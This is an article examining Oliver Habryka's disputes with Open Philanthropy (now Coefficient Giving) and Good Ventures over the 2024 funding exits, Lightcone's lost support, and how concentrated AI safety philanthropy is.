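# Oliver Habryka's criticism of Open Philanthropy and the concentration of AI safety funding

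## What Good Ventures stopped funding in 2024

Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, best known for the internet forum LessWrong. He is a persistent critic of Open Philanthropy, the dominant philanthropic funder of AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophe. Habryka argues that the field depends too heavily on this one funder, that its main donor's concern for reputation has narrowed what it can support, and that its 2017 grant to the AI company OpenAI was part of a harmful strategy. The dispute over reputation became public in June 2024, when Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of the money Open Philanthropy directs, announced that it would stop funding several kinds of work, including some of Habryka's.

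Most of the people involved belong to the effective altruism movement, the rationalist community, or both. Effective altruists try to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, and the movement's donors have paid for malaria prevention, farm animal welfare and the reduction of global catastrophic risks. The rationalist community is smaller and consists of the people and projects that grew up around LessWrong and share an interest in sound reasoning and the dangers of AI. Habryka has worked in both, running the first EA Global, effective altruism's main conference, before he took charge of LessWrong around 2017. Lightcone Infrastructure's fundraising appeal of late 2024 describes how the organization bought a Berkeley hotel for $16.5 million and turned it into Lighthaven, a campus for conferences and visiting researchers. Lightcone has since built the website for *AI 2027*, a widely read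 scenario of rapid AI progress. In 2026 it also opened a grant round for several funders at once, which Zvi Mowshowitz described in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*.

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, saying it wanted to advise many donors rather than mainly one (Coefficient Giving, 2025). By then it had helped Good Ventures give away more than $4 billion, and the partnership continued. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that it directed over $200 million from other donors that year, more than double the previous year's amount.

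### How a grant was made

Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Unusually for a foundation, it employs no full-time staff and relies on the recommendations of Open Philanthropy and of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, according to its website. In an interview with Stanford PACS (2026), a university centre for the study of philanthropy, Tuna said that the couple had worked with GiveWell to create a separate project, instead of hiring their own staff, so that other donors could use its research too. That project grew into Open Philanthropy.

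Open Philanthropy's program officers, each a specialist in one field, were therefore responsible for choosing grants. Helen Toner's *Our Grantmaking So Far* describes their process. An officer who came across a promising project first found out how much money it needed, for what and by when, what the risks were, and who else might fund it. The officer then asked colleagues for permission to express "strong interest" to the applicant, so that nobody spent weeks on a proposal with no chance of being funded. The officer and applicant then settled the details, and the officer sought approval from senior staff.

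Open Philanthropy left its officers considerable discretion. Under a rule it had added by 2017, senior staff had to understand and support the case for at least half of an officer's grantmaking. For at least 90 percent, they had to be able to imagine supporting the case if they knew more. The rest could go ahead after basic checks. Toner contrasted this arrangement with foundations where a board or benefactor reviews proposals at periodic meetings.

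Open Philanthropy's staff could legally only recommend grants. According to its *Governance* page, most recommendations went to a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, an account from which a public charity makes grants on its donors' advice. Tuna and Moskovitz supplied most of the fund's money. Other recommendations went directly to Good Ventures. The body that held the money made the formal decision, so Open Philanthropy warned applicants that its approval did not legally guarantee funding. Coefficient Giving still makes formal recommendations.

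The couple also sat on both of Open Philanthropy's governing boards, so they could always have objected, but they went along with the staff. Moskovitz wrote in 2024 that he had "deferred for a really long time, until it became too much".

### The June 2024 announcement

Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding "a handful of sub-causes", which were specific areas of work within its larger funding areas. Together they made up less than 5 percent of its annual grantmaking, and less than 10 percent of any one focus area. It would not close any whole programme, and it expected to keep increasing its giving in the areas it kept. But by default it would not enter any new causes in the near term. Rapid expansion had stretched its leaders too thin, and they wanted fewer strategies, ones they believed in and had time to engage with. The foundation told the affected grantees that the decision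 did not reflect the value of their work, and conceded that it was very likely passing up significant opportunities to do good.

It also stated that Good Ventures, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, confirmed this when he told the effective altruism community the news. He apologised to grantees for the surprise, and later added that Good Ventures had not deferred to his staff on the costs and benefits.

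Berger said that, in addition to the exits, his staff would set a higher bar for any recommendation likely to draw on the donors' limited time and attention. The two percentages in the announcement measure only the grantmaking that Good Ventures was ending. They leave out proposals that program officers would decide not to put forward because of the higher bar, and nobody has published an estimate of those.

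### Which areas lost their funding

Good Ventures published no list of the areas it stopped funding. Berger named only one example, research on digital minds, which asks whether AI systems could have interests that count morally. Strictly, this was an area his staff had hoped to enter, not one they were leaving. A second example comes from Moskovitz, the donor, who cited insect welfare, as opposed to the welfare of chickens, cows and pigs, as work that took up his energy without his being convinced of it.

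The rest of the list comes from people who discussed the announcement online. One commenter, who knew the animal welfare field best, reported four areas:

- wild animal welfare, including harms that humans cause to wild animals;
- the welfare of all invertebrates, farmed shrimp among them;
- digital minds;
- gene editing, though the commenter did not know whether this extended to human uses such as work against malaria.

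Habryka also named insects and wild animals. A later account of the finances of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that had published on shrimp and farmed insects with Good Ventures' money, is consistent with these reports. The Navigation Fund, another donor, committed to sustaining Rethink Priorities' insect work through 2026, but the organisation's other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding. Another commenter said that overall funding for farm animal welfare did not shrink and that the money moved to other strategies within the same budget.

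Habryka added rationalist community projects to the list. Some months later he also claimed that Open Philanthropy would fund almost nothing on the American political right. One reader replied, "This is false." Others cited counterexamples, including Open Philanthropy's grants to the Niskanen Center for immigration policy and its 2021 grant for a criminal justice project at the American Conservative Union. The 2021 grant, at least, is weak evidence about a policy that dates from 2024. Habryka replied that several people at or close to Open Philanthropy had told him about this reluctance, and complained that a bare denial gave him nothing to examine.

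### Sub-causes or associations

The sharpest disagreement was over what kind of rule Good Ventures had adopted. Good Ventures had announced its decision in terms of sub-causes, which suggests that it was choosing some subjects and dropping others. Habryka thought this was a poor description, based on an email he had received and what he had heard from others. He believed Good Ventures was "blacklisting various specific methods, associations or conclusions" that people might arrive at while pursuing the same aims as Moskovitz. His main example was Lightcone. It worked on AI safety, the area Good Ventures said it wanted to concentrate on, but Open Philanthropy could apparently no longer recommend a grant to it. Habryka asked Moskovitz to let Open Philanthropy's staff judge whether Lightcone's work reduced the risk from AI, or to judge it himself, rather than rule out a whole community because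 he disliked how it was run.

Moskovitz at first held to the language of the announcement: Good Ventures was cutting down the number of things it had to answer for. He took the charge of a blacklist as coming close to an accusation of lying, which Habryka denied having intended. But as the exchange went on Moskovitz gave a good deal of ground on the facts. He had begun, he wrote, by trying to "take a scalpel to the problem", and had found that his impression of a grant when he approved it told him too little about how it would turn out. He could not know every grantee personally, and he did not sufficiently trust Open Philanthropy's judgement to do the sorting for him. Hence "broad strokes were pragmatically needed". He no longer wished to be responsible for the rationalist community, even if supporting it seemed likely to do good on balance. (His reasons for feeling responsible are a dispute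 of their own.)

Moskovitz has since deleted his forum account, as the podcast episode *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* noted in May 2025. His comments now appear without his name, alongside anonymous comments by other people, but some replies thank him by name, which leaves little doubt that these remarks are his.

He never adopted the word "blacklist" and continued to describe the policy as a reduction in priority areas. One could defend that description, since Open Philanthropy had always classed its support for Lightcone as building the community of people who work on catastrophic risks, and "rationalist community building" could count as a sub-cause of that. But if Good Ventures had only left a sub-cause, it could still fund an organisation's other work. Lightcone Infrastructure reported that Good Ventures would take no recommendation for a project with almost any amount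 of "rationality community building" in it, even where this was a small part of what the organisation did and the case for the grant rested on other grounds. If that is accurate, the rule applied to whole organisations rather than to a subject, and Habryka's description is the better one.

Moskovitz's remarks about broad strokes and about a community he no longer wanted to answer for fit Habryka's account. The exact threshold, though, comes from Habryka, who called the lines confusing and thought Good Ventures was still working them out. He told the podcast's hosts that this uncertainty meant the rule excluded more projects in practice. He said a project's reputational risk had to be obviously low, because program officers had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. Open Philanthropy declined to record an episode in reply and answered in writing.

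After the exchange, Habryka wrote that the announcement should have been clearer about the nature of the policy, but that he would not call it a lie.

### What Lightcone lost

Open Philanthropy had begun to withdraw from Lightcone before June 2024. Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023) records its last large award to Lightcone, $2.96 million over two years. LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects received $2.59 million, and the other $370,000 was an "exit grant" for everything else Lightcone did. Habryka says that after six months of delay, and before asking how much he needed, the staff told him they had no interest in funding his projects outside LessWrong. The 2024 decision ended the remaining support, including support for LessWrong.

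The 2023 award averaged about $1.5 million a year. Lightcone Infrastructure expected to spend about $3 million in the twelve months after its 2024 appeal, and had about $200,000 in the bank. Its annual spending had already fallen from $8 million to $3 million, but most of that drop came in 2023, and much of it was due to the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in late 2022. FTX's charitable fund had been one of Lightcone's three big supporters. Lightcone returned about half of the money it had received from the fund and spent another 15 percent of it on lawyers.

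Open Philanthropy's staff thought the money had been well spent, at least in part. In 2020 they asked about 200 people whose work on catastrophic risks they thought promising what had influenced them, and used the answers to estimate how much each organisation spent per unit of impact. The estimates were $46 for LessWrong, $88 for the careers adviser 80,000 Hours, and $223 for the Centre for Effective Altruism and its forum combined. Eli Rose, a grantmaker who had handled several of the Lightcone grants, commented on the 2024 appeal that LessWrong and its sister site, the AI Alignment Forum, had been strongly positive for AI safety. He added that the surveys captured harm badly, and guessed that returns on additional money fell off faster for LessWrong than for many other grantees, perhaps by a factor of three to ten. He had no strong view about Lightcone's other projects.

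Rose's comment, which Lightcone Infrastructure reprinted in its December 2025 appeal, is the closest thing to an official account of the case. Because of "Good Ventures' decision to exit this broad space", Open Philanthropy never decided whether to keep funding Lightcone, or at what level, and Rose was not sure what it would have decided. The comment supports Habryka's view of how broad the exclusion was, but not the stronger claim that Good Ventures overruled a favourable decision, because the staff never reached one.

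This made Habryka an interested party. He was arguing with the man whose decision had cost his organisation a principal source of income, and his fullest statements of the rule come from fundraising appeals, where he gives the loss of institutional funders as a reason to donate. Moskovitz and Rose corroborate parts of his account of the exclusion, but he is the only source for its finer details.

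### What has reopened since

On 1 October 2025, Open Philanthropy announced a partial reversal. Good Ventures was now open to supporting work on digital minds and would consider, case by case, a wider range of recommendations in right-of-centre AI policy and a couple of smaller areas, such as macrostrategy (the study of which large developments matter most for humanity's long-term future). Open Philanthropy played down the change because by then it was directing more money from other donors and wanted to hear about good projects whether or not they suited Good Ventures.

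Good Ventures' willingness to look at a "wider" range implies that it had been working with a narrower one, a restriction that the 2024 announcement had not mentioned. In the earlier argument about the political right, Habryka was therefore correct that a limit existed, at least in AI policy. But "wider" also implies that the earlier range was not empty, which would make the limit milder than he had described.

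Neither the update nor the announcement of the new name seven weeks later mentioned wild animals, invertebrates or the rationalist community. In December 2025 Lightcone Infrastructure wrote that Coefficient Giving "appears to continue to have some kind of blacklist" against recommending grants to it. Coefficient Giving has published no rule that would confirm or rule this out. Habryka expected Lightcone to depend mainly on private individuals throughout 2026. He needed about $2 million from them and thought Lightcone would close if it raised less than $1.4 million.

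## Whether AI safety depends too much on one funder

Habryka saw Lightcone's loss as a symptom of a wider problem. He wrote in 2024 that Open Philanthropy was "by far the biggest funder in the field", with the AI companies themselves as the main alternative. He argued that, as a result, organisations with only one plausible funder learn its views and plan around them, and anyone who wants to start a rival fund may have to ask that same funder for money. Without a rival, he argued, if a single donor changes his mind, the people he stops funding have nowhere else to get money.

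It is hard to check whether organisations really adapt in this way. Habryka's example was FAR AI, a research organisation. His impression was that Open Philanthropy had pushed it towards training new researchers and away from intellectual work that FAR AI considered important. Another commenter, who minded Open Philanthropy's political caution less than Habryka did, also complained of an "intellectual monoculture". This commenter thought Open Philanthropy's leaders had steered much of the field's talent into one strategy, testing AI models for dangerous abilities and having companies write safety policies around the results.

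Late in 2024, a member of Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy team responded to such complaints by saying that its grantees disagreed very often and sometimes advocated nearly opposite policies. The staff member added that it had funded hundreds of people who rejected major premises of its work, including some who doubted that AI posed a catastrophic risk at all. This is a good answer to the charge that Open Philanthropy paid only for agreement, but a weaker one to the charge that it set the agenda, since a funder can tolerate dissent and still determine which lines of research get enough money to hire people.

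Habryka also described one way that concentrated funding reinforces itself. METR, which tests AI models, and the Alignment Research Center mostly avoided Open Philanthropy's money to limit conflicts of interest. They therefore took up a very large share of what other donors could give, which left everyone else more dependent on Open Philanthropy.

Habryka's example of a donor changing his mind is the June 2024 exits, but the sums involved were modest. A few communities lost their funding with little warning, though the field as a whole kept its income.

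### The S-process and Lightspeed Grants

Habryka had spent years working on alternatives to Open Philanthropy. The main one was the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), founded in 2019, which mainly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Its listed grants grew from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024, and Tallinn has said that they leave out about half of his philanthropy.

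Habryka helped build the SFF's method, the S-process (the S stands for simulation). Several recommenders read the applications, and each states how much they would value another dollar for each organisation, given what it already has. That value normally falls as funding increases, because the first $100,000 might pay for a director and the tenth $100,000 for a nicer office. Software then simulates the spending, with recommenders taking turns to put money into whatever they value most at that moment. If two of them favour the same organisation, the first one's contribution lowers the value of another dollar there, so the second one's money moves to another project sooner. Donors choose which recommenders to trust and look at where the next million dollars would go before deciding how much to give.

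This method gives recommenders an incentive to free-ride. A recommender who expects colleagues to fund a popular group can hide their enthusiasm for it and save their budget for something else. In 2026, Habryka told Austin Chen, founder of the grant platform Manifund, that this was one reason for donors to decide last. Donors can then read the recommenders' reasoning and withhold money from anyone who seems to be manipulating the process.

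Lightspeed Grants was Lightcone's attempt to open this grantmaking system to donors other than Tallinn. Habryka said that Open Philanthropy had declined to fund it and had discouraged him several times from working on Lightspeed or the SFF. He stopped work on Lightspeed largely because Open Philanthropy cut Lightcone's funding in 2023.

One commenter found the complaint odd, arguing that Tallinn was the natural person to pay because he already wanted to make large donations, and that the result would be an independent donor. If Open Philanthropy paid, the commenter argued, the arrangement would look more like Open Philanthropy distributing its own money through others. Habryka replied that he had asked only for development and running costs, not for money to give away, and that Lightspeed was meant to bring in donors beyond Tallinn. But he conceded that it was "not a crazy decision" for Open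 Philanthropy to think Tallinn better placed to fund the work. He said the discouragement had done more damage, and that he had heard most of it in casual conversations with staff and people close to them.

The 2023 exit grant supports Habryka's account of the refusal. His claim that Open Philanthropy staff discouraged him relies on his memory of informal conversations, and the staff's side is missing. Moskovitz did not dispute the claim. He said he was sorry if Open Philanthropy had dissuaded Habryka, and he accepted "a good deal of responsibility" for the time the field had lost.

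Open Philanthropy was probably not alone in this. Another commenter blamed senior effective altruists in general for relying on two funders, Open Philanthropy and FTX, and for talking people out of "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate. Moskovitz recalled that when FTX appeared "it felt like plurality was happening". After FTX collapsed, he became fixated on the problem again.

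### How concentrated the money is

In the 2024 argument, Habryka put spending on AI safety at about $400 million a year and Open Philanthropy's grants for technical research at about $50 million. Another commenter thought the smaller figure weakened his case. The commenter said Open Philanthropy's website listed only two grantmakers for technical safety, whose money went mostly to four organisations and some academics, so it was "not actually a very big funder". Habryka agreed that people often overlooked this, but said he was also counting policy work and the training of new researchers, where Open Philanthropy did much more. He also thought its limited technical giving had helped AI companies become the dominant employers of safety researchers, which he regretted because he thought the companies had poor incentives.

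The commenter's guess of $50 million was close to the $46 million in technical grants that Coefficient Giving later reported for 2024. In 2025 it gave $157 million, having concluded that technical work now lacked money and people more than promising ideas. The objection was fair when the commenter made it but out of date a year later. One of Habryka's own guesses is also out of date. In 2024 he listed Redwood Research, though he was quite uncertain about it, among the organisations he thought could no longer get Open Philanthropy's money. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant and that Coefficient Giving funds it.

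The best overall estimates come from the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of grantmakers from mid-2026. They are rough. Some money appears twice because funders give to one another, and the 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving covers only published grants. The largest entries, counting only work on AI safety, are these:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
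| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| SFF | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $20 million |

Coefficient Giving supplied a little under three quarters of the money in 2025, counting the few smaller funders on the list. Its technical grants alone came to about as much as all the other funders together gave to AI safety. In 2026 its share is expected to fall to about 56 percent, while the total from everyone else rises roughly fivefold. In March 2026 Coefficient Giving warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because it would put long-term growth first if it had to choose. If it only repeated its 2025 total, its share could fall to about a third. Habryka's premise was plainly true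 of 2025, but it is quickly becoming less true.

Much of the new money comes from the AI industry. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and its $250 million also covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. Longview advises wealthy donors, and Chen had the impression that Anthropic employees who could already sell shares planned to give mostly through it. He had heard that about $100 million might come in during 2026 and $10 billion in 2027. Habryka found the $10 billion very plausible, although he expected a lot of it to sit in bank accounts first. Other newcomers are smaller. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offers around $10 million, with Macroscopic Ventures, for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer.

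Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, published after Anthropic had gone public, raised the problem that many AI safety donors have much of their wealth tied up in AI. He suspected this was true of Tallinn and Moskovitz, and it is obviously true of AI company staff and the OpenAI Foundation. Tallinn has described his policy as investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety, and said it resembled Moskovitz's. Having more such donors makes the field safer from one person's change of mind, but a crash in AI shares could still hit nearly all of them at once. One of the people Chen consulted thought this might not matter much, because money would be less useful to AI safety if AI had stalled.

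### One adviser for several donors

Nobody in the 2024 exchange argued that relying on one donor was good. Berger called it "a structural risk", especially for work on global catastrophic risks, and said that more donors would make the field more stable and reduce the time and energy that its dominance required of Good Ventures. Moskovitz told Habryka that he felt "quite aligned" with him on the subject. A bystander raised doubts about having more funders, saying that FTX's rapid spending had supported projects that embarrassed everyone else, and that a field with many funders loses the ability to hold such projects back.

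Habryka and Moskovitz disagreed about what attracts donors. Habryka thought the unusual intellectual work that Open Philanthropy had once supported helped attract Tallinn and the cryptocurrency entrepreneurs Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb. Moskovitz doubted that they would have stayed away without it, and thought a different approach might have built a much larger coalition. Many of the new donors since then grew rich from AI, and rising share prices probably explain their giving better than either theory does.

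Berger and Habryka's more practical disagreement was about where new donors should go for advice. Berger wanted them to work with Open Philanthropy, but Habryka advised against it. He thought that if a donor with more than about $200 million appeared, some of Open Philanthropy's staff should leave and set up a separate organisation, on friendly terms with the old one. He reasoned that a new donor would almost certainly be smaller than Good Ventures and that outsiders would struggle to tell whose money had paid for what, so Open Philanthropy's staff would keep weighing Moskovitz's reputation and priorities even when advising someone else.

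Moskovitz answered that his "apparent power" came from the lack of other funders, not from formal control. He added that even this applied only to the "weird" causes, because Open Philanthropy already worked with other donors on other causes and he did not get in their way. He offered to leave the board, or to enlarge it so that his vote counted for less. He also doubted that a separate organisation would shield him, since FTX had been separate and outsiders had still grouped him with its founder. Another commenter thought Habryka was too pessimistic about the long run, and suggested that many think tanks had started with one backer and later advised several.

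The staff member who wrote in late 2024 said that Open Philanthropy regularly advised more than 20 other philanthropists on catastrophic risks. They said it had helped direct tens of millions of dollars from these donors in a year, some of it to organisations that Good Ventures had recently dropped. This counts against Habryka's criticism, because it means the staff did recommend work that their largest donor had stopped funding. But the same person said that the other donors declined most of its recommendations. Habryka concluded that a refusal from Good Ventures still sharply reduced an organisation's chances of being funded. He also expected staff who had to follow Good Ventures' preferences to become worse at judging the projects it disliked.

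Habryka went further and claimed that Good Ventures accounted for 95 percent or more of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. The staff member denied it, and Habryka offered to bet. Coefficient Giving has since reported that it directed over $1 billion in 2025 across all its causes. That total, the $200 million from other donors and the growth rates it reported imply that other donors' share was roughly 15 percent in 2024 and 20 percent in 2025. By a simple count, Habryka's figure was too high, but his bet excluded grants that those donors would have made anyway, and nobody has published the numbers needed to settle it on those terms.

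Coefficient Giving also enlarged its partnerships team from two people to ten during 2025. Donors evidently do not share Habryka's reluctance to use Coefficient Giving. The best test of whether they get independent advice would be how much of their money goes, on its recommendation, to projects that Good Ventures has refused to fund, but the letter does not break down the $200 million that way. Lightcone reported in December 2025 that Coefficient Giving still would not recommend grants to it. This fits Habryka's prediction, though Lightcone is his own organisation.

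### Lightcone Commons

By 2026 Habryka distrusted philanthropic advisers in general. A rich donor, he told Chen, has to trust an adviser with a fortune, even though the adviser's results are very hard to measure and the adviser has a strong incentive to recommend whatever sounds good. He thought GiveWell had once overcome this problem by publishing its reasoning so that anyone could check it, and that Coefficient Giving had largely stopped doing so. He called the enthusiasm for Longview partly "a con" because he thought many effective altruists endorsed it out of fear that the money would otherwise never reach charity.

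He had also lost patience with the SFF, which he described as risk-averse. It required every recommender to look at every application, and in 2026 it stopped making its fast "speculation grants" to advocacy organisations. By his estimate, this delayed between $3 million and $10 million for about 25 groups that had been counting on it. Mowshowitz, a recommender in that round, was more favourable to the SFF but agreed that the process was breaking down. Recommenders were supposed to consider more than 200 applications in 30 hours. Since the SFF does not depend on Moskovitz's money, these complaints suggest that having a second funder does not by itself fix the faults Habryka found in Open Philanthropy.

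His remedy is Lightcone Commons, a version of the S-process for any number of donors, with about four rounds a year. Evaluators can keep to subjects they know. According to Lightcone Commons, donors see all the applications and nearly all the evaluations before committing money, and two donors who want to fund the same project split the cost in proportion to what each is giving in that round. Donors can follow the platform's evaluators, bring their own or choose grants themselves. This answers Habryka's objection to a shared adviser fairly directly, because donors don't have to go through a single staff to fund applicants. However, Lightcone still recruits many of the evaluators, and busy donors may well defer to them.

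Habryka now also has a commercial interest in the argument. Donors pay a 5 percent fee, with 2 percent going to evaluators and 3 percent to Lightcone, so when he criticises Coefficient Giving and Longview, he is criticising competitors. A $20 million round would bring Lightcone about $600,000 before costs. Four such rounds a year would bring in more than the roughly $2 million it had sought from private individuals for 2026. Lightcone was still running LessWrong and Lighthaven that November, so the closure it had warned of did not happen. An organisation can therefore survive losing Good Ventures' funding, but few others own a popular forum where they can ask for donations.

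The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists Tallinn, Moskovitz himself, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants, among the platform's first donors. The size of Moskovitz's contribution is not public. Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund* shows that the nonprofit Ought has since begun taking applications for its own fund through the platform. By November 2026 Lightcone Commons had decided its first round of grants, which Mowshowitz had expected to total about $20 million, or roughly 1 percent of the money forecast for AI safety that year.

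## The dispute with Moskovitz over reputation and responsibility

Habryka's complaint about reputation is mostly about what happens when staff have to guess what a donor will tolerate. Open Philanthropy's staff were intermediaries between the applicants and the donor, whereas donors on Lightcone Commons can read the applications themselves. Habryka thinks Moskovitz became more worried about his public image between mid-2023 and early 2024. Moskovitz agrees that he narrowed what he would fund but disputes the motive, and he believes a donor is responsible for what his money supports.

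### How guesswork removes good projects

Habryka says that Good Ventures used to turn down almost nothing that Open Philanthropy recommended. Program officers therefore had few refusals to learn from when Moskovitz became more selective. In Habryka's account, an officer who judged a project good now had to consider whether Moskovitz might object to its subject, its staff or their friends, and seldom had a chance to ask him. An officer who recommended the wrong project could lose some of Moskovitz's trust, but hardly anyone would notice if the officer wrongly dropped one. Officers therefore held back projects they were unsure he would accept, along with those he would have refused.

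Suppose, for illustration, that the staff find 20 good projects, of which the donor would refuse 2. The staff can see that 8 of the 20 are somewhat controversial, but cannot tell which 2 he would refuse. If they recommend only the other 12, 8 good projects go unfunded, even though the donor would have refused only 2 and could truthfully say that he had refused none.

Whether staff would behave this way depends on how bad a refusal is for them. Each doubtful project in the example has a three-in-four chance of approval, so dropping it makes sense only if a refusal is more than three times as bad as an approval is good. That would be a strange view if a refusal only meant a wasted proposal, but it is more plausible if every doubtful case takes up the donor's time, even when he approves it. Berger's higher bar for proposals that needed the donors' attention suggests that Open Philanthropy took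 this into account.

Habryka thought Open Philanthropy could not publish its limits, because doing so would annoy people and cause the embarrassment the limits were meant to prevent. Applicants had to infer them from who had lost funding. Those who did would avoid controversial statements and colleagues, and the work they decided not to do would not appear in any record of rejected proposals.

People on the other side have given this some support. In June 2024 Habryka predicted that Open Philanthropy's staff, if surveyed, would say they could no longer make a "non-trivial chunk" of their most valuable grants. Someone who appears to be Berger accepted "non-trivial" in reply, but called Habryka's other word, "huge", a judgement call. Moskovitz conceded that "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions", said he had not intended it, and promised to reduce it if he could. But he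 was relying on Habryka's reading of how the staff felt, which he trusted more than his own because he did not work in their office. His admission shows that he found the claim believable, but it does not independently confirm the effect.

Habryka gave his fullest account in the 2025 podcast episode *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*. Its hosts, Timothy Telleen-Lawton and a colleague, called the episode "pretty one sided" and said that neither they nor Habryka were happy about that. They read Open Philanthropy's written response at the end and invited anyone who disagreed to argue with Habryka in another episode.

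Good Ventures may not be the reason for every missing grant. One anonymous participant in the 2024 discussion had gathered from people who dealt with Open Philanthropy's leaders that some of those leaders also wanted to stop funding the abandoned areas. Another commenter suspected that Open Philanthropy had become more cautious because Holden Karnofsky, its co-founder and former chief executive, had stepped back. Habryka corrected a listener who thought he had blamed only the donor, saying that Open Philanthropy had also made serious mistakes.

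### The people Habryka thought unfundable

Later in 2024 Habryka wrote that he could not think of anyone he would credit with creating or shaping AI safety or the rationalist community who could still get Open Philanthropy's money. He named 13 people, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom; Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays gave rise to LessWrong; and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. He also listed organisations, including Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and SPARC and ESPR, two summer programmes for teenagers. Austin Chen reposted the comment under Tremlett's *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* (2024), a forum post that asked affected groups to come forward. Chen added three projects he was involved with, Manifold, Manifund and the forecasting festival Manifest. Open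 Philanthropy had never funded any of them, and he speculated that Manifest's choice of speakers had made them look risky.

Habryka had labelled the comment speculation, and he soon qualified it. He accepted that Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, could very likely get funding. He named Carl Shulman, another early AI safety researcher, as a counterexample, and thought there was about an even chance that Open Philanthropy had excluded Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research. He explained that by "unable to get funding" he meant unable to get it for the work a person considered most important. This last qualification makes the claim much harder to refute, since a researcher whom Open Philanthropy would readily fund to do something else still counts as unfundable.

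Other people found problems that Habryka had missed. One commenter pointed out that Open Philanthropy had given the Future of Humanity Institute £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, the latter then the largest donation in the history of Oxford's philosophy faculty. Habryka replied that he was describing Open Philanthropy in 2024, but the institute had closed by then, so nobody could test the prediction. Joe Carlsmith, another of the 13, was working at Open Philanthropy at the time.

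The exclusion of the two summer programmes, SPARC and ESPR, has another possible explanation. Jamie Harris, who ran a similar programme called Leaf, reported in the comments on Tremlett's post that Open Philanthropy had stopped making community-building grants for high-school students and other minors. Such a rule could have excluded SPARC and ESPR even if Moskovitz had no objection to rationalists.

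Luke Muehlhauser, the member of Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy team who had defended its record on dissent, thought outsiders should not infer reasons from refusals. In *lukeprog's Quick takes* (2024), he wrote that most of the guesses he had heard about why Open Philanthropy declined something were wrong. This is a fair objection to most of Habryka's list, but it does not apply to Lightcone, where Open Philanthropy's own staff gave the reason. For most of the other names, Habryka was predicting how Open Philanthropy would respond to applications that nobody had made.

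Akash, a LessWrong commenter who had complained of an "intellectual monoculture" at Open Philanthropy, partly agreed with Habryka. Akash did not mind a funder avoiding offence or leaving parts of the rationalist community, but thought Habryka's picture of the inoffensive grantee was about right. Akash separately complained that Open Philanthropy had tried to block or restrain several efforts to explain the dangers of AI to policymakers in plain terms, because it considered the messengers too inexperienced. Akash accepted that some of this gatekeeping might have prevented harm, and thought it had eased over time. If this account is right, the staff also had their own reasons for caution, which had little to do with Moskovitz's feelings about rationalists.

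### Policy work on the political right

Habryka's most specific claim was that Open Philanthropy did not want to fund policy work "even slightly right of center". He attributed this to Moskovitz, a major donor to the Democratic Party, and thought it would make AI policy more partisan, because organisations that depended on Open Philanthropy would steer away from Republicans. Zachary Robinson, who ran the Centre for Effective Altruism, replied, "This is false". Habryka responded with the answer he thought Robinson should have given, which was that Open Philanthropy had a large left-leaning bias but would overcome it in many cases if a project looked good enough. He added that Robinson probably believed something like this, so he seems to have regarded his own "even slightly" as open to correction.

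To check the claim, he then gave OpenAI's o1-preview model a spreadsheet of Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants and asked whether any had gone to right-of-centre political organisations in the United States. It found none. Jeff Kaufman, a forum member, suggested asking the same question about the left, and the model listed 11 of the 151 grants, worth about 4 percent of the money. These included grants to two groups that campaign for more housing, an animal law clinic and the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Kaufman doubted that the housing, animal and health grants were left-wing in the relevant sense, and Habryka was not impressed with the answer either. Without those grants, the spreadsheet contains hardly any political giving, so the absence of right-wing grants is weak evidence of bias.

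Muehlhauser provided better evidence. He wrote in his post that Open Philanthropy regularly recommended right-of-centre AI policy work "to several funders". A commenter noticed that he hadn't said whether these included Good Ventures. Five days later Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures had told his team "some time ago" that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He called the boundaries fuzzy and "pretty far" from what Habryka had claimed. He added that Good Ventures funded plenty of work that engaged with Republicans, such as the Horizon Fellowship, which places fellows in both parties' congressional offices. Another reader asked which kinds of advocacy he meant and got no answer.

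Habryka had already said that Open Philanthropy funded bipartisan groups, and that many of its staff would have liked to fund more organisations on the right. He expected Horizon to lose support if it became publicly associated with Republicans, but did not expect the same with Democrats. Akash suspected that many of the bipartisan projects leaned left, and suggested asking what share of their staff were Republicans.

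The two sides also disagreed about why there were so few right-of-centre grants. Muehlhauser said that millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available for such work, but that in years of searching his team had found only a few projects that met its standard. Habryka replied that Open Philanthropy did not know most of the people who could do the work, partly because of earlier choices by it and Good Ventures. Muehlhauser was in a much better position to know how many proposals his team had seen. But good proposals would also be scarce if potential founders on the right had concluded that the largest funder did not want them, so his statement about the available money does not settle which explanation is right.

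Berger's October 2025 update implied that Good Ventures did restrict what it would fund, though less severely than Habryka had described, and Muehlhauser's account supports this.

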